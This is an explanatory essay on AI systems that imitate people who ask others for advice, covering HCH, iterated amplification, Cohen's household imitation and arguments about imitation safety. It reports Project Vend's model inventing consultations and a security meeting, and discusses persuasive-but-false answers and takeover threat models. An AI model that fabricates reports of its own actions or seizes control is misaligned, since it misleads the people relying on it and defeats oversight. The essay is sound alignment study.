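# When an AI that imitates people imitates their asking for advice

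## What an imitator does when the person would ask someone else

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an AI system by example rather than by giving it a goal. The designers record what a person did in many situations and train the system to predict what that person would do next. The system, called an imitator, then acts on its prediction. It picks up the person's habits along with their skills, including the very common habit of asking somebody when faced with an unfamiliar decision. That habit is awkward to imitate, because predicting that the person would phone someone leaves open who, or what, would answer.

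This question arises in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, because some proposals rely on advice from imitated people. An imitated adviser may also ask for advice, so imitating one person can lead to imitating many. There are four main views on who should answer.

### Predict the person, then do what they would do

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define imitation learning as approximating an expert's policy, meaning the rule that takes the expert from a situation to an action, using a record of how the expert behaved. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, the record is a list of pairs: what the expert saw, and what the expert did. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the usual training objective. For each action $a$ in the record, the model pays a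 penalty of

$$-\log \pi(a \mid h, g)$$

where $h$ is what had happened up to then, $g$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person really took. A model that gave the person's choice a probability of one half pays about 0.7. One that gave it one in a hundred pays about 4.6. Training adjusts the model until the penalties across the whole record are small.

The learner is meant to act as the expert would, so that the user does not need the expert, or any human, when a decision has to be made. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis stress that the learner is not, in general, supposed to outdo the expert.

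Today's language models are based in large part on the same idea. They first learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same objective to instructions paired with good responses, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Later stages reward the model for responses that people prefer, so a finished chatbot is no longer a pure imitator. But people do build purer ones. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026), a paper on inventory control, describes fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on recorded human responses so that it could stand in for a manager. The aim was a "faithful proxy" that had a human's limits of judgment and lacked the model's robotic precision.

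Suppose Dana is an engineer at a water utility that has years of her work on file: sensor readings, messages, log entries, and what she did after each. Someone trains an imitator on the file and uses it to run the night shift. At two in the morning, a monitor detects a contaminant in a pattern no one anywhere has seen before. The options are to keep supplying water, close the intake, or tell the public not to drink. The imitator has to predict what Dana would do.

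The file doesn't show what she would do, since she never faced this situation. *Physical AI* notes that a low error on the record doesn't guarantee success in use, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system meets. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are somewhat more hopeful about new cases, so long as they share some structure with the old ones. Here the shared structure is probably not chemical, but the file does show that Dana asks someone when a reading makes no sense to her. So the imitator's best-supported prediction about the strangest night of her career may be that she phones someone, rather than anything about valves.

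An imitator could match Dana's final decisions fairly well without asking anyone for advice. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports how far models differ from people in the way they carry out a task, on a scale where zero means no difference. Off-the-shelf models, including GPT-5, scored between 0.86 and 1.65. Centaur, a large model fine-tuned on records of human choices, scored 0.44. Models trained directly on the features of the human process scored as low as 0.22, though the gains shrank on tasks that called for different features. Asking for advice is part of Dana's process, and a system that learned only from her final decisions could easily lose it.

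### What Dana wants from each call

Dana would consult three people. She would ask the engineer at the next desk to check her reasoning, in case she has misread the trend or forgotten that someone recalibrated the monitor on Tuesday. She would phone Omar, a toxicologist, because she doesn't know what the compound does to people. And she would phone her manager, because she wants permission before cutting off a town's water and somebody to share the responsibility.

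Psychologists have found much the same mixture. In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), people received low, medium or high levels of training on a judgment task in which some judgments mattered more than others. The researchers then replaced feedback with advice. Even experienced judges took a little advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help outright. Everyone took more from advisers with more experience than themselves, and the bigger the gap, the more they took, as one would expect of people trying to improve their answers. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

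Their three motives (accepting help, improving judgment, sharing responsibility) don't exactly match Dana's three calls. "Improving judgment" covers both the colleague's check and Omar's facts, and an imitator's designer has reason to keep those apart, since a check can come from someone who knows no more than Dana does. *More Than an Answer*, a study of how people at work get usable knowledge from one another, makes finer distinctions between solutions, referrals to other people or databases, a reformulated problem, validation, and legitimation. Dana's colleague offers validation, or tells her she is asking the wrong question. Omar offers a solution or a referral. Legitimation is the closest match to what she wants from her manager.

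*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest survey of the evidence. It covers 143 studies and continues from an earlier review, *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006). Uncertainty makes people seek advice, both in firms and in the laboratory. They prefer advisers who are experts and who are like them. In Dana's case, those two preferences point to different people, Omar and the engineer at the next desk.

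A faithful imitator would also have to reproduce people's less flattering tendencies. Overconfident people ask for advice less, and so do people who fear that asking will make them look incompetent. People also tend to underuse the advice they get. In estimation tasks they move, on average, about a third of the way from their own figure to the adviser's. If Dana thinks the safe limit is 30 units and Omar says 60, a typical person in her position ends up near 40. The effect is weaker when people choose between options than when they estimate a number. The imitator therefore has to predict both Omar's answer and how far Dana would move toward it.

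Psychology has better evidence about what Dana would do with advice than about when she would ask for it. Only 29% of the studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed dealt with seeking or giving advice, while 69% dealt with how people use it. In most of the laboratory studies, participants never choose whether to ask; the experimenter shows them someone else's opinion.

Sharper tests suggest that responsibility is a motive in its own right. In *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026) had people judge which of two circles held more dots, sometimes for their own payoff and sometimes for a whole group's. Deciding for the group lowered their confidence but not their accuracy, and telling them how well they were doing did not close the gap. Quadrupling the stakes with nobody else involved left confidence unchanged, so money alone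 does not explain the drop. When participants could pass the choice to a panel of experts who were right 90% of the time, they did so more often if the group's payoff depended on it. When the panel was right 70% of the time, they passed the choice on equally often whoever's payoff was at stake. Dana, who is deciding for a town, may well feel less sure than she has reason to be and want to hand the decision to someone highly reliable.

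In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020), participants chose between lotteries, either alone or as one vote in a group of five. After a bad result on their own, they were more likely to join the group for the next round, though about half of the participants stuck to one mode nearly all the time whatever happened. El Zein and Bahrami also give the example of a doctor who writes down that her colleagues confirmed a diagnosis, and who can then better defend herself against a charge of malpractice. Her colleagues' agreement helps her defense even if they added nothing to the diagnosis.

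### Who picks up the phone

Suppose the imitator predicts, correctly, that Dana would call Omar. There are four things that could happen next.

The imitator might make up the advice without asking anyone. Suppose it works by writing Dana's incident log. In her old entries, she often phones an expert and notes the reply, so the most likely next line is that she phoned Omar and he thinks a short exposure is harmless. Nobody phoned Omar, but the log continues as if he had given this advice, and the intake stays open.

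Something similar happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. The model hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, the firm helping with the experiment. The next day its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and it used what it had supposedly learned there to explain its odd behaviour to staff. The model is old by now and wasn't trained to imitate any particular shopkeeper, and Anthropic did not work out what triggered the episode. But the episode does show that a system that produces text can report a consultation, and act on it, without having consulted anyone.

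Or the imitator could use a simulated consultation, in which a copy of Dana answers in place of Omar. The system starts a second run of the same imitator, gives it the question Dana would have asked Omar, and passes the reply back to the first run. The copy has only Dana's knowledge, but it can work on that question alone.

The answer could also come from an imitation of Omar, which may not need a file on him as large as the one on Dana. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, points out that people mostly write about what they know, so a model trained to predict the typical answer to any question will sound like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on bugs. It will also sound like an astrologer on astrology. A model trained on many people may therefore have both a toxicologist's knowledge and an engineer's. But it would answer as a typical toxicologist,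 who may or may not agree with Omar.

This case is less distinct from the one where nobody answers than it looks, because Omar's supposed reply in Dana's log is also a sort of prediction about Omar. But that reply only has to look normal in a log written by Dana, whereas an imitation of Omar has to answer the question as a toxicologist would.

Finally, the imitator could stop, call the real Omar, and wait for his answer. This is deferral, and it gives up part of what made imitation attractive, because a human now has to be available at two in the morning.

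The same four possibilities exist for the colleague and the manager, and a designer doesn't have to choose the same one for all three calls.

### How one question becomes many

When the real Omar replies, the imitator only has to predict what Dana would do with his answer. Imitating Omar as well creates a new problem, which takes three steps to explain.

1. The imitator predicts that Dana would ask Omar about the compound. To carry on predicting Dana it needs his reply, so it sets about predicting Omar.
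2. Omar has never met this reading either. He would not answer off the top of his head. He would call Ines, an analytical chemist, to ask whether the monitor could be mistaking one compound for another. A faithful prediction of Omar includes that call, so the imitator now needs Ines's reply.
3. Ines would want to speak to someone at the firm that built the monitor, and that person would want to speak to someone else.

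Each answer sits inside the one before it:

$$\text{Dana}(\text{reading},\ \text{Omar}(\text{question},\ \text{Ines}(\text{question},\ \dots)))$$

The imitator can't fill in Dana's action until it has something to put in place of the dots, and it may never get that. A copy of Dana runs into the same difficulty in fewer steps, because it finds the reading as strange as she did and would also like to ask someone. This can happen even if Omar isn't unusually timid. *More Than an Answer* lists referrals because another person's name is one of the things people get when they ask.

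A consultation tree is a diagram of who asked whom, with Dana's question at the top and each further question one level down. Its depth is the number of levels, and its branching is the number of questions each person asks. These trees grow fast. If everyone makes three calls, as Dana does, one reading on one night leads to 3 imitated people on the level below her, 9 on the next and 27 on the one after that, or 39 in all.

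The four views differ on who should give the advice. In one, a copy of Dana sits at every point in the tree, an arrangement that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In another, the advisers are imitations of Omar, then Ines, and so on through the people who would really have been asked. In a third, the imitator asks the real Omar and waits for his answer. The last view is that none of these is a solution, because no arrangement of imitated advisers is enough, however good the imitations. None of the four recommends leaving the request for advice unanswered, though this may well happen if the imitator's designers never consider who should answer it.

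## The view that the adviser should be a copy of the same person

Christiano arrived at the idea of using copies of a single person while working on a different problem, how to supervise an AI that might become more capable than its supervisor. In December 2014 he suggested letting the supervisor use the AI as an assistant. In his example, an AI called Arthur takes whichever action it predicts a human called Hugh will rate most highly. Clever actions are hard to rate, so Hugh asks Arthur for help. Arthur in turn gives the help it predicts Hugh will rate most highly, and Hugh can ask Arthur for help with those ratings too, and so on.

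Christiano called this bootstrapping. The definition is endless, but nobody has to carry it out in full. Hugh rates a sample of Arthur's proposals, and a model learns from the ratings. Arthur is a poor assistant at first, but as it improves, Hugh judges better with its help than he would alone, so the next batch of ratings is better too. Christiano expected this to continue until the limit was the technology rather than Hugh's own intelligence.

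Arthur seeks approval and doesn't imitate anyone. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, another of Christiano's essays, is about AIs that learn by imitation. An AI that imitates an expert is unlikely to pursue a goal hostile to the expert, but it also has no obvious way to become better than the expert. Christiano's answer was to have the AI imitate an expert who has AI assistants, which learn in the same way. A chess expert might want one assistant to evaluate moves and another to pick out the key considerations, so the expert has to demonstrate those jobs as well as choosing moves. Christiano also noted that in some domains this would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with a "gratuitous human in the loop", and that in a convincing demonstration of the method the human would have to add something.

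Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, reduces this to a definition. Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a self-referential joke that Christiano credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the idea's best-known critics.

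Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. *Epistemology of HCH* compares it with an older proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which defines what someone truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and could catch their own biases. Coherent extrapolated volition gives a designer a goal but no way to build it, while HCH has a structure that a designer can try to approximate.

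### What would have to change on Dana's night shift

Dana already consults people, and an imitator of Dana already has to deal with that. But her ordinary habit is some distance from HCH.

Copies of Dana replace all her advisers, including Omar and her manager. Instead of phoning Omar about the compound, she types the toxicology question into the machine and gets back what she would say if she were given that question and a machine of her own. *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano's earlier version of the idea, is less restrictive. It gives the person a few days for each question and lets them write programs, run experiments or consult a friend. They also have an oracle that returns their own considered judgment about any other question. Under those rules Dana could still phone the real Omar, but the machine would then have to predict what she says after talking to him, which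 again raises the problem of who plays Omar.

Answers also arrive instantly. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of Christiano's work by Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to split up thinking among many people, explains why. If Dana had an hour and each answer took time, all the work in the tree below her would have to fit within that hour, and consulting copies would gain her very little. With human workers in place of copies, stopping the clock while a worker waits would solve this, but it would also give the worker extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a fresh worker continue from the first worker's notes when the answer came back.

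Finally, the designers have to give Dana questions, let her consult the current machine, and train the imitator on recordings of what she does. Her existing file holds years of phone calls but no examples of her questioning something that answers as she would. An imitator trained on that file can't learn from examples how she would phrase a question to herself or how far she would trust the reply. So imitating Dana as she normally works does not yield HCH, however accurate the imitation.

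*Implementing our considered judgment* describes how the recording might go. The system keeps a log of questions and answers, and it answers a new question by predicting what would come next in the log. It does this alone 99% of the time. On the other 1% of occasions it also brings in the person, who answers a training question with the machine's help, and her answer joins the log. Call the machine $J$, and call $R^J$ the answers she gives when she can consult $J$. If the predictions are perfect, then

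$$J = R^J$$

and the machine is a fixed point, a way of answering that stays the same when she is free to consult it. (Christiano notes that at least one always exists, provided the answers can be random.)

He pointed out a flaw in his first version of the scheme, which drew its training questions at random. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so a machine could handle 99.999% of them properly and still be wrong about every question anyone cares about. Dana might also behave oddly if a supposedly random string turned out to be a sensible question about water treatment. The fix was to have the predictor learn which questions come up in use, including the ones Dana asks the machine, and to draw the training questions from those.

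### Predicting Dana with a flawed machine

Christiano defined buildable versions of HCH, because no real imitation is perfect and so nobody can build HCH itself. For a prediction algorithm P, HCH-P is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCH-P. He warned that HCH-P is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH.

Chess shows how they differ. Suppose someone asks Dana whether White can force a win from a certain position. *Implementing our considered judgment* gives her a method. For each of White's possible moves, she asks the machine whether White can still force a win with Black to play. She answers yes if any of the answers is yes. If the position is already checkmate, she says who has won. With perfect copies at every level, and some care about games that repeat positions, she would be right about any position, even if she is a weak player.

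Suppose the perfect copies are replaced with P, which is a good predictor but has a blind spot. P predicts that Dana would call a certain rook ending a draw, when in fact White wins it. One move earlier, White's only winning move leads into that ending. Dana consults the machine about each move, gets "no" every time, and answers "no". HCH-P also answers "no", which correctly predicts Dana's answer. The mistake can spread up the tree in this way even when every prediction above it is accurate.

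If P had to predict HCH's answer, no flawed machine would be involved. HCH gets chess right, so P would do best to work out who really wins. P might have learned from thousands of recorded games that White usually does, and would probably answer yes.

Christiano expected HCH-P to make worse predictions in general, but he preferred it because it is much easier to implement. The designers can give Dana today's machine, see what she says, and correct P, but they can't look up what HCH would have said. Another version of *Humans consulting HCH* raises the same problem for a system that looks for the output HCH would score most highly. Christiano thought such a system was much more likely to choose good actions than one whose outputs are scored by a person with an imperfect assistant, but ordinary training methods don't apply because no one can supply HCH's scores.

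HCH-P can't be more capable than P, and Christiano said he didn't know whether it would be as capable. His intuition was that it probably wouldn't be. He was more hopeful about max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner looks for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH.

One possible reason for the difference is that P may contain information that never shows up in a prediction of Dana. Suppose P has learned from the records of many utilities that readings like tonight's tend to come before a pump failure. If neither Dana nor any copy of her would think of the pump, an accurate prediction of Dana won't mention it. A max-HCH system could try "check the pump" as an answer, and Dana, with help, might see that it was a good one. But then a machine is searching for whatever answer Dana will rate highly, and that answer may be persuasive but false.

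### Weak and strong HCH

*Epistemology of HCH* explains that people now call the 2016 definition weak HCH because Christiano later extended it. In weak HCH, Dana sends a question to a copy of herself, gets an answer, and has no further contact with that copy. In strong HCH, she can ask the same copy follow-up questions. Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to text or to another copy that the reader can open or pass along unopened. Christiano often means the strong version when he writes "HCH" with no qualifier, so readers may need to check which version a given argument needs.

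Pointers matter because each copy has limited time to read. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million items, which nobody could read in a fifteen-minute slot. Dana would have the same trouble with ten years of sensor readings. In weak HCH, a question about the readings has to contain the readings. With pointers, she can ask whether the log at pointer 1 contains anything like the trace at pointer 2. The copy who gets that question can split the log in half, pass each half to another copy without reading it, and combine the two short replies.

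To allow follow-ups, Ought treats each copy as a saved state. When Dana sends a message, she gets back a reply and a pointer to the copy as it is after replying. She can then write either to that copy or to the earlier one, which has no memory of the exchange. This works for software, but real people can't be returned to an earlier state, so anyone testing the idea with human workers has to put the memory into written notes. Follow-ups could also leave Dana with less to do. If one copy can keep working on a problem indefinitely, she may end up just telling it to carry on.

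*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* measures the gap between the two versions with tools from theoretical computer science. It assumes that a person can solve any problem in the class P (unrelated to the predictor P), which contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Under this assumption, an imitation of one person can solve the problems in P and no others.

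In the proof for weak HCH, each copy receives a description of a computer's memory partway through a calculation, works out one step, and passes the updated description to the next copy. The copy that sees the calculation finish reports the result, which the earlier copies pass back up. This works as long as the description is short enough for one person to handle. A follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, improved the result to EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. Strong HCH's pointers remove the limit on length, since each copy only has to open the part of memory that the next step uses. Strong HCH can therefore reach R, the set of all yes-or-no questions that a computer could settle given unlimited time.

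So in theory the whole tree can do vastly more than any person in it. Readers of the first post raised two objections. One was that nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P, so safety arguments about the ideal system in the proofs won't carry over to whatever people do build. The other was that real people don't fit the assumption, since a person can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is an easy problem by the standards of complexity theory. That reader still thought it useful to know what a perfectly trained system would do, which seems a fair way to take the proofs. They show that the tree structure doesn't itself impose a low limit on what the system can do, but they leave open how much a tree of real people could do.

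### The amplification and distillation loop

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method, Iterated Amplification, which has two parts. In amplification, a person $H$ answers questions with the help of several copies of a model $X$, a combination written $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. In distillation, $X$ learns to give the same answers directly.

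With Dana as $H$, the loop has four parts.

1. The system picks a question, such as whether to close the intake on a certain reading. Dana asks $X$ a smaller question, perhaps whether this monitor has given false alarms after recalibration. She reads the reply and asks another. After a fixed number of these she writes her answer, and the system stores the whole exchange.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns from the stored exchanges to predict Dana's moves, both the questions she asks and the answers she ends with.
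3. $H'$ takes Dana's place and works through many more questions with help from $X$, which produces a large set of questions paired with answers.
4. $X$ trains on those pairs, so that it learns to go straight from question to answer.

All four run at the same time. The second model is meant to save Dana time. It only has to learn how she splits questions and combines answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. But it has to keep learning, because Dana's behaviour depends on the replies she gets, which change as $X$ improves.

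At the start $X$ answers at random, so Dana gets no useful help and can answer only the easy questions. $X$ learns to copy those answers. Dana can then break a slightly harder question into easy ones and get sensible replies from $X$. $X$ learns to copy her answers to the harder questions too, which lets her answer still harder ones. At each point Dana with $X$ is a little better than $X$ alone, and $X$ keeps learning from her answers, which get better as $X$ improves.

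Each round runs only one layer of the consultation tree, with Dana or her stand-in at the top and $X$ underneath. The depth grows over training because the replies from $X$ already reflect earlier rounds in which Dana consulted a weaker $X$. If all goes well, Christiano and colleagues write, the result approximates "an exponentially large team of copies" of the person.

The finished model approximates the team's answers, but it doesn't have to split questions up as Dana did, and it may learn shortcuts that deal with a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, since solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient. But someone who trusts the system because "it's just a lot of Danas" is relying on a description of how its training answers were produced, and the model itself may work quite differently.

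The loop trains $X$ to predict what Dana says after consulting $X$, so it is an attempt to build HCH-P, and the chess problem applies to it. A wrong answer from $X$ can lead Dana to give a wrong answer, which $X$ then learns.

The method depends on Dana doing better with several copies of $X$ than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues give an example where that seems plausible, which is comparing two designs for a city's transit system. One copy might estimate building costs while another looks for groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly, and each can divide its question further. A person then weighs the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts, and the hope is that $X$ learns those judgments along with the skill. The division of labour needn't be efficient, because $X$ could still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. The copies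 also don't compete with each other for status or influence, as human colleagues might. The paper's experiments used a hand-written program in Dana's place, so they couldn't test whether real people are good at dividing up questions and combining the answers.

### Why anyone would trust the result

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the version that relies on pure imitation "imitative amplification" and says that its limit is HCH, a tree of humans consulting humans. If a model keeps training to match a person who consults that model, HCH is the only fixed point where the process can settle. Reaching it requires the model to become a perfect predictor on every possible input, which would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A real model trained toward HCH will therefore fall short of it somewhere, and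 knowing the limit isn't enough to predict where.

HCH is attractive because it contains only people whom the designers chose. An AI trained to earn a reward will find whatever earns it, including things nobody wanted. In the tree, only copies of Dana look for solutions. Hubinger hopes that all the "optimization power", the effort that goes into finding and selecting answers, comes from humans whose conduct the designers can control. He contrasts this with "memetic selection", in which an idea does well in the tree because it spreads easily. If his hope holds, a town that trusts Dana with a hard decision has some reason to trust a million copies of her, who together can work out things that she can't.

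Hubinger says this depends on who the people are and what they do. They could follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. *Epistemology of HCH* argues that good intentions can also cause trouble, applying to the tree an argument that Joe Collman first made about a different scheme. Suppose Dana wants above all to do good, and a copy of her gets a minor question about pipe corrosion. If the copy has something far more valuable to tell the world, such as a cure for a disease, she may write that down instead. A good person might well do this, but it leaves the copy that asked about corrosion without an answer.

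Christiano worried about a trade-off between safety and ability. If Dana is guarded, she asks only for things she can check and refuses to read anything that might persuade her to make a mistake. Her tree is then more likely to reflect what she wants, but it gets less done. Christiano asked whether a prudent person could have both safety and ability, and he left the question open.

Christiano also considered whether an ordinary adult is clever enough for the scheme to work. *Implementing our considered judgment* concedes that a four-year-old with unlimited access to copies of herself would not arrive at sensible views on political economy, and that a much smarter being might think the same of us. He replied that adults, unlike four-year-olds, know to ask things like "How should I approach this question?", and that a few days is long enough to use the answer. He thought there was a good chance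 that this puts adults over a threshold beyond which more consultation keeps helping, but he had no proof of that outside tidy domains like chess.

### A billion days, one at a time

Rafael Harth remarked in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* that HCH is a family of schemes, which vary with who the person is and how long each copy gets to think. Another commenter, cousin_it, found it hard to have any intuition about a tree with no limits, and asked instead about the hardest problem a tree could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree had ten levels in total.

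If the person at the top counts as level one, there are 10 people on level two, 100 on level three, and a billion on level ten. At a day each, the number of person-days is

$$1 + 10 + 10^2 + \dots + 10^9 = \frac{10^{10} - 1}{9} = 1{,}111{,}111{,}111$$

or about 1.1 billion, roughly three million years of one person's time. (If the ten levels all sit below the person at the top, the total is about 11 billion.) Nine-tenths of the days belong to the bottom level, where people have nobody to ask. They are the base case, and each of them has to answer from what one person can work out in a day.

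Christiano replied that it depended on the human, but he guessed that this tree was in the right range to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if it had pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic.

His guess is more plausible than it sounds if the questions come one after another. Dana can read the first answer before she writes the second question, and use what she has learned to write it. Her copies can do the same. The billion days then form something like a single long train of thought, passed from one copy to the next in notes. Pointers would help a great deal, because without them everything the tree has discovered must fit into messages that someone can read in a day and still have time to think.

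cousin_it wasn't persuaded. One day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and no copy ever gets a second day. Somebody in the middle of the tree would have to make progress on curved spacetime having met derivatives that morning. cousin_it asked Christiano to describe what the people at different levels would typically do with their day, and the thread ends without an answer.

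## The view that the people who would have been asked should be imitated too

A copy of Dana could stand in for the colleague who checks her reasoning, but it couldn't supply any toxicology that she doesn't know. So anyone who wants to know what Dana would do that night has a reason to imitate Omar as well, and then Ines, whom Omar would call. On this view, the AI should imitate the whole group of people who would have contributed to the decision.

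### A household at a keyboard

In 2019 the AI researcher Michael Cohen asked whether just imitating humans might be enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, if there were many imitations running much faster than people. He imagined a group of people living in a house together. Someone shows them images, videos and audio files on a computer, and they type their responses. They take turns at the keyboard, help each other and get time off. A system learns from the record to predict what the household would type next.

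A system that imitates a household doesn't have to simulate every conversation. If two members argue for an hour and then type a reply, only the reply goes into the record. The utility could similarly record its control room instead of Dana alone. The system would then imitate the colleague at the next desk too, and his checks on her reasoning would affect the control room's recorded output. Omar works somewhere else, so he would have to count as a second household.

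Cohen's design allows for that. All the households' records go into one long sequence, and each household has a number, which appears in front of whatever that household saw. To get household 2's response, the operator puts a 2 in front of the question. One model can then learn from everybody's data, and the operator still chooses whom it imitates. With names in place of numbers, the same model could answer as Dana or as Omar. (Cohen also had the system call in the real people when it was unsure, so his scheme is partly a proposal for deferral.)

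A less demanding option would be to let the imitation of Dana guess Omar's side of the call. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, gave an example in reply to Cohen that shows the drawback. Suppose two systems are trying to trick someone into revealing a password, and each can model one person perfectly. One models the victim and tests its messages on that model. The other imitates a human con artist, so it has only the con artist's rough idea of the victim. Wei Dai meant this to show a weakness of imitation in general, but it also applies to Omar, because an imitation of Dana knows him only as well as Dana does.

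### Managers instead of a fixed tree

Cohen thought that copies of his imitator might do better than HCH if they worked in a flexible management hierarchy. Managers could decide how much computing power each copy gets and change who reports to whom, whereas HCH has a fixed tree. If three of Dana's advisers had each started checking whether the monitor was faulty, a manager could leave one on it and send the other two to find out what happened upstream.

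He also objected that if the real person who trains HCH ends up as a manager who hands out work, the machine gets no further training in the work itself, such as making a good spreadsheet for a manager to read.

The complaint about training is the weaker of the two. Christiano's training questions include the ones the person asks the machine, so the real Dana would sometimes have to make the spreadsheet. As for flexibility, the copies in strong HCH can probably use follow-up questions and pointers to act out any reporting structure they like. The hierarchy's advantage is more practical, since people have worked in organisations for a long time and left records of it, while nobody has experience of managing a million copies of themselves.

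### One equation for each person

HCH needed only one equation, $J = R^J$. With different advisers, everyone needs their own. Let $D$, $C$, $M$, $O$ and $I$ be the imitations of Dana, her colleague, her manager, Omar and Ines. Then

$$D = R_D^{\,C,\,O,\,M} \qquad\quad O = R_O^{\,I,\,D} \qquad\quad I = R_I^{\,O,\,\dots}$$

and so on, where $R_D^{\,C,O,M}$ is what Dana would do if she could consult those three. If everybody is the same person, the equations collapse into $J = R^J$.

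$D$ also appears in Omar's equation, because he may want to ask Dana how long the water takes to reach the first houses before he says anything about exposure. So Dana asks Omar, who asks Dana, and the consultation tree becomes a network with loops. The loops have to stop somewhere for anyone to get an answer.

It also starts to matter which run of an imitation takes the call. In weak HCH, any fresh copy of Dana will do. But if Dana and Ines both ring Omar, he remembers the first call when he takes the second. The system must either keep one Omar running or start two, who may contradict each other. Wei Dai noticed a similar problem in Cohen's design. If the system makes a fresh guess about the person at every step, it might report good weather, then bad weather when asked again. Cohen's fix was to make one guess for each unbroken series of steps, though he admitted that answers before and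 after a real person stepped in could still disagree.

In HCH the designers choose everyone, whereas here they choose only Dana, who chooses Omar, who chooses Ines. The person Ines would call at the monitor's maker may have reasons to say the monitor is fine, and a faithful imitation would include those reasons. But if Dana tends to dismiss odd readings as false alarms, a million copies of her will too, whereas Omar might not. For a network of a few dozen people, the mixture of people seems safer, since the utility already relies on it. In a much larger network, though, almost everyone would be a stranger to the designers.

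Imitating these people also requires data about them. The utility has nothing like Dana's file for Omar or Ines, who would presumably have to agree to being imitated. The same few experts would fill many of the 39 places below Dana in the earlier tree, but the utility would still need a record of each one.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai doubted that anyone could afford imitations this good. He argued that making an imitation accurate enough to be safe is a much narrower goal than making an AI that is merely capable, and that it requires more specific and more expensive data. Cohen answered that the two are about equally hard, because a goal-seeking AI has to model the world, including the people in it, and an imitator has to model people, who themselves model the world.

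Wei Dai replied that a goal-seeking AI can choose how closely to model people, and a crude model is often enough. An imitator has no way to determine in advance which details matter, so it may spend effort on details such as which picture sets off which old memory. Cohen said the imitator only has to imitate people accurately in the situations they will actually be in, and that its errors would mostly involve quirks that have little to do with the task. He granted that imitation probably takes some extra effort but thought the amount was small.

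Cohen's reply is stronger for advisers than for Dana, because the imitation of Omar only has to get right what he says about toxicology on the phone. It can be quite wrong about how he drives. But Omar has never been asked tonight's question on the phone either.

Wei Dai also asked whether the imitations would remember their childhoods. Cohen said a good enough one would, though the memories would be false. Wei Dai then asked how an imitation would invent childhood memories if the training data contained none, and whether it might panic when it realised they were made up. Cohen didn't know how it would invent them. He thought panic was worth considering, but a minor worry compared with the usual fears about AI, so long as the people being imitated were well adjusted.

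A more practical problem is that the imitations work faster than real people can follow. When a real person provides more training data, they have seen only some of what the imitation has done, so the system learns to predict someone who is still catching up. Wei Dai compared the result to a programmer with amnesia, who forgets everything between steps but can reread old work and leave notes. Cohen agreed, adding that a single step could produce a large chunk of a program, and withdrew an earlier suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from a textbook. The forgetting matters more for experts than for most people. If Ines tells Omar that the monitor confuses two compounds, the real Omar will remember it next month, but his imitation might need to find it in the notes.

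### Whether a group of imitations would be safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would very likely not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took over and let everyone die would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. Most of the paper rebuts six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator hijacking its output for its own purposes. Cohen and Hutter do consider AIs that plan over the long term dangerous, because designers train those to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible.

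One reader objected that nobody has ever had the option of total control, so there is no evidence about what people would do with it. Another replied that there would be many imitators at once and that none would become all-powerful overnight.

The argument is about an imitator of one person, and it extends to some groups better than others. Dana, Omar, Ines and their contacts have never come close to taking over anything, so a good imitation of the group shouldn't either. The argument is harder to extend to very large groups. One of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter take from the writer Gwern Branwen, is that an imitator might infer that it is a character in a story about a superintelligent AI and act out the ending. They reply that it would be imitating a human author, and no human author can write a plan that would actually take over the world. But people want large networks of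 imitations because such networks could work out things that no single author can, so this reply becomes less reassuring as the network grows.

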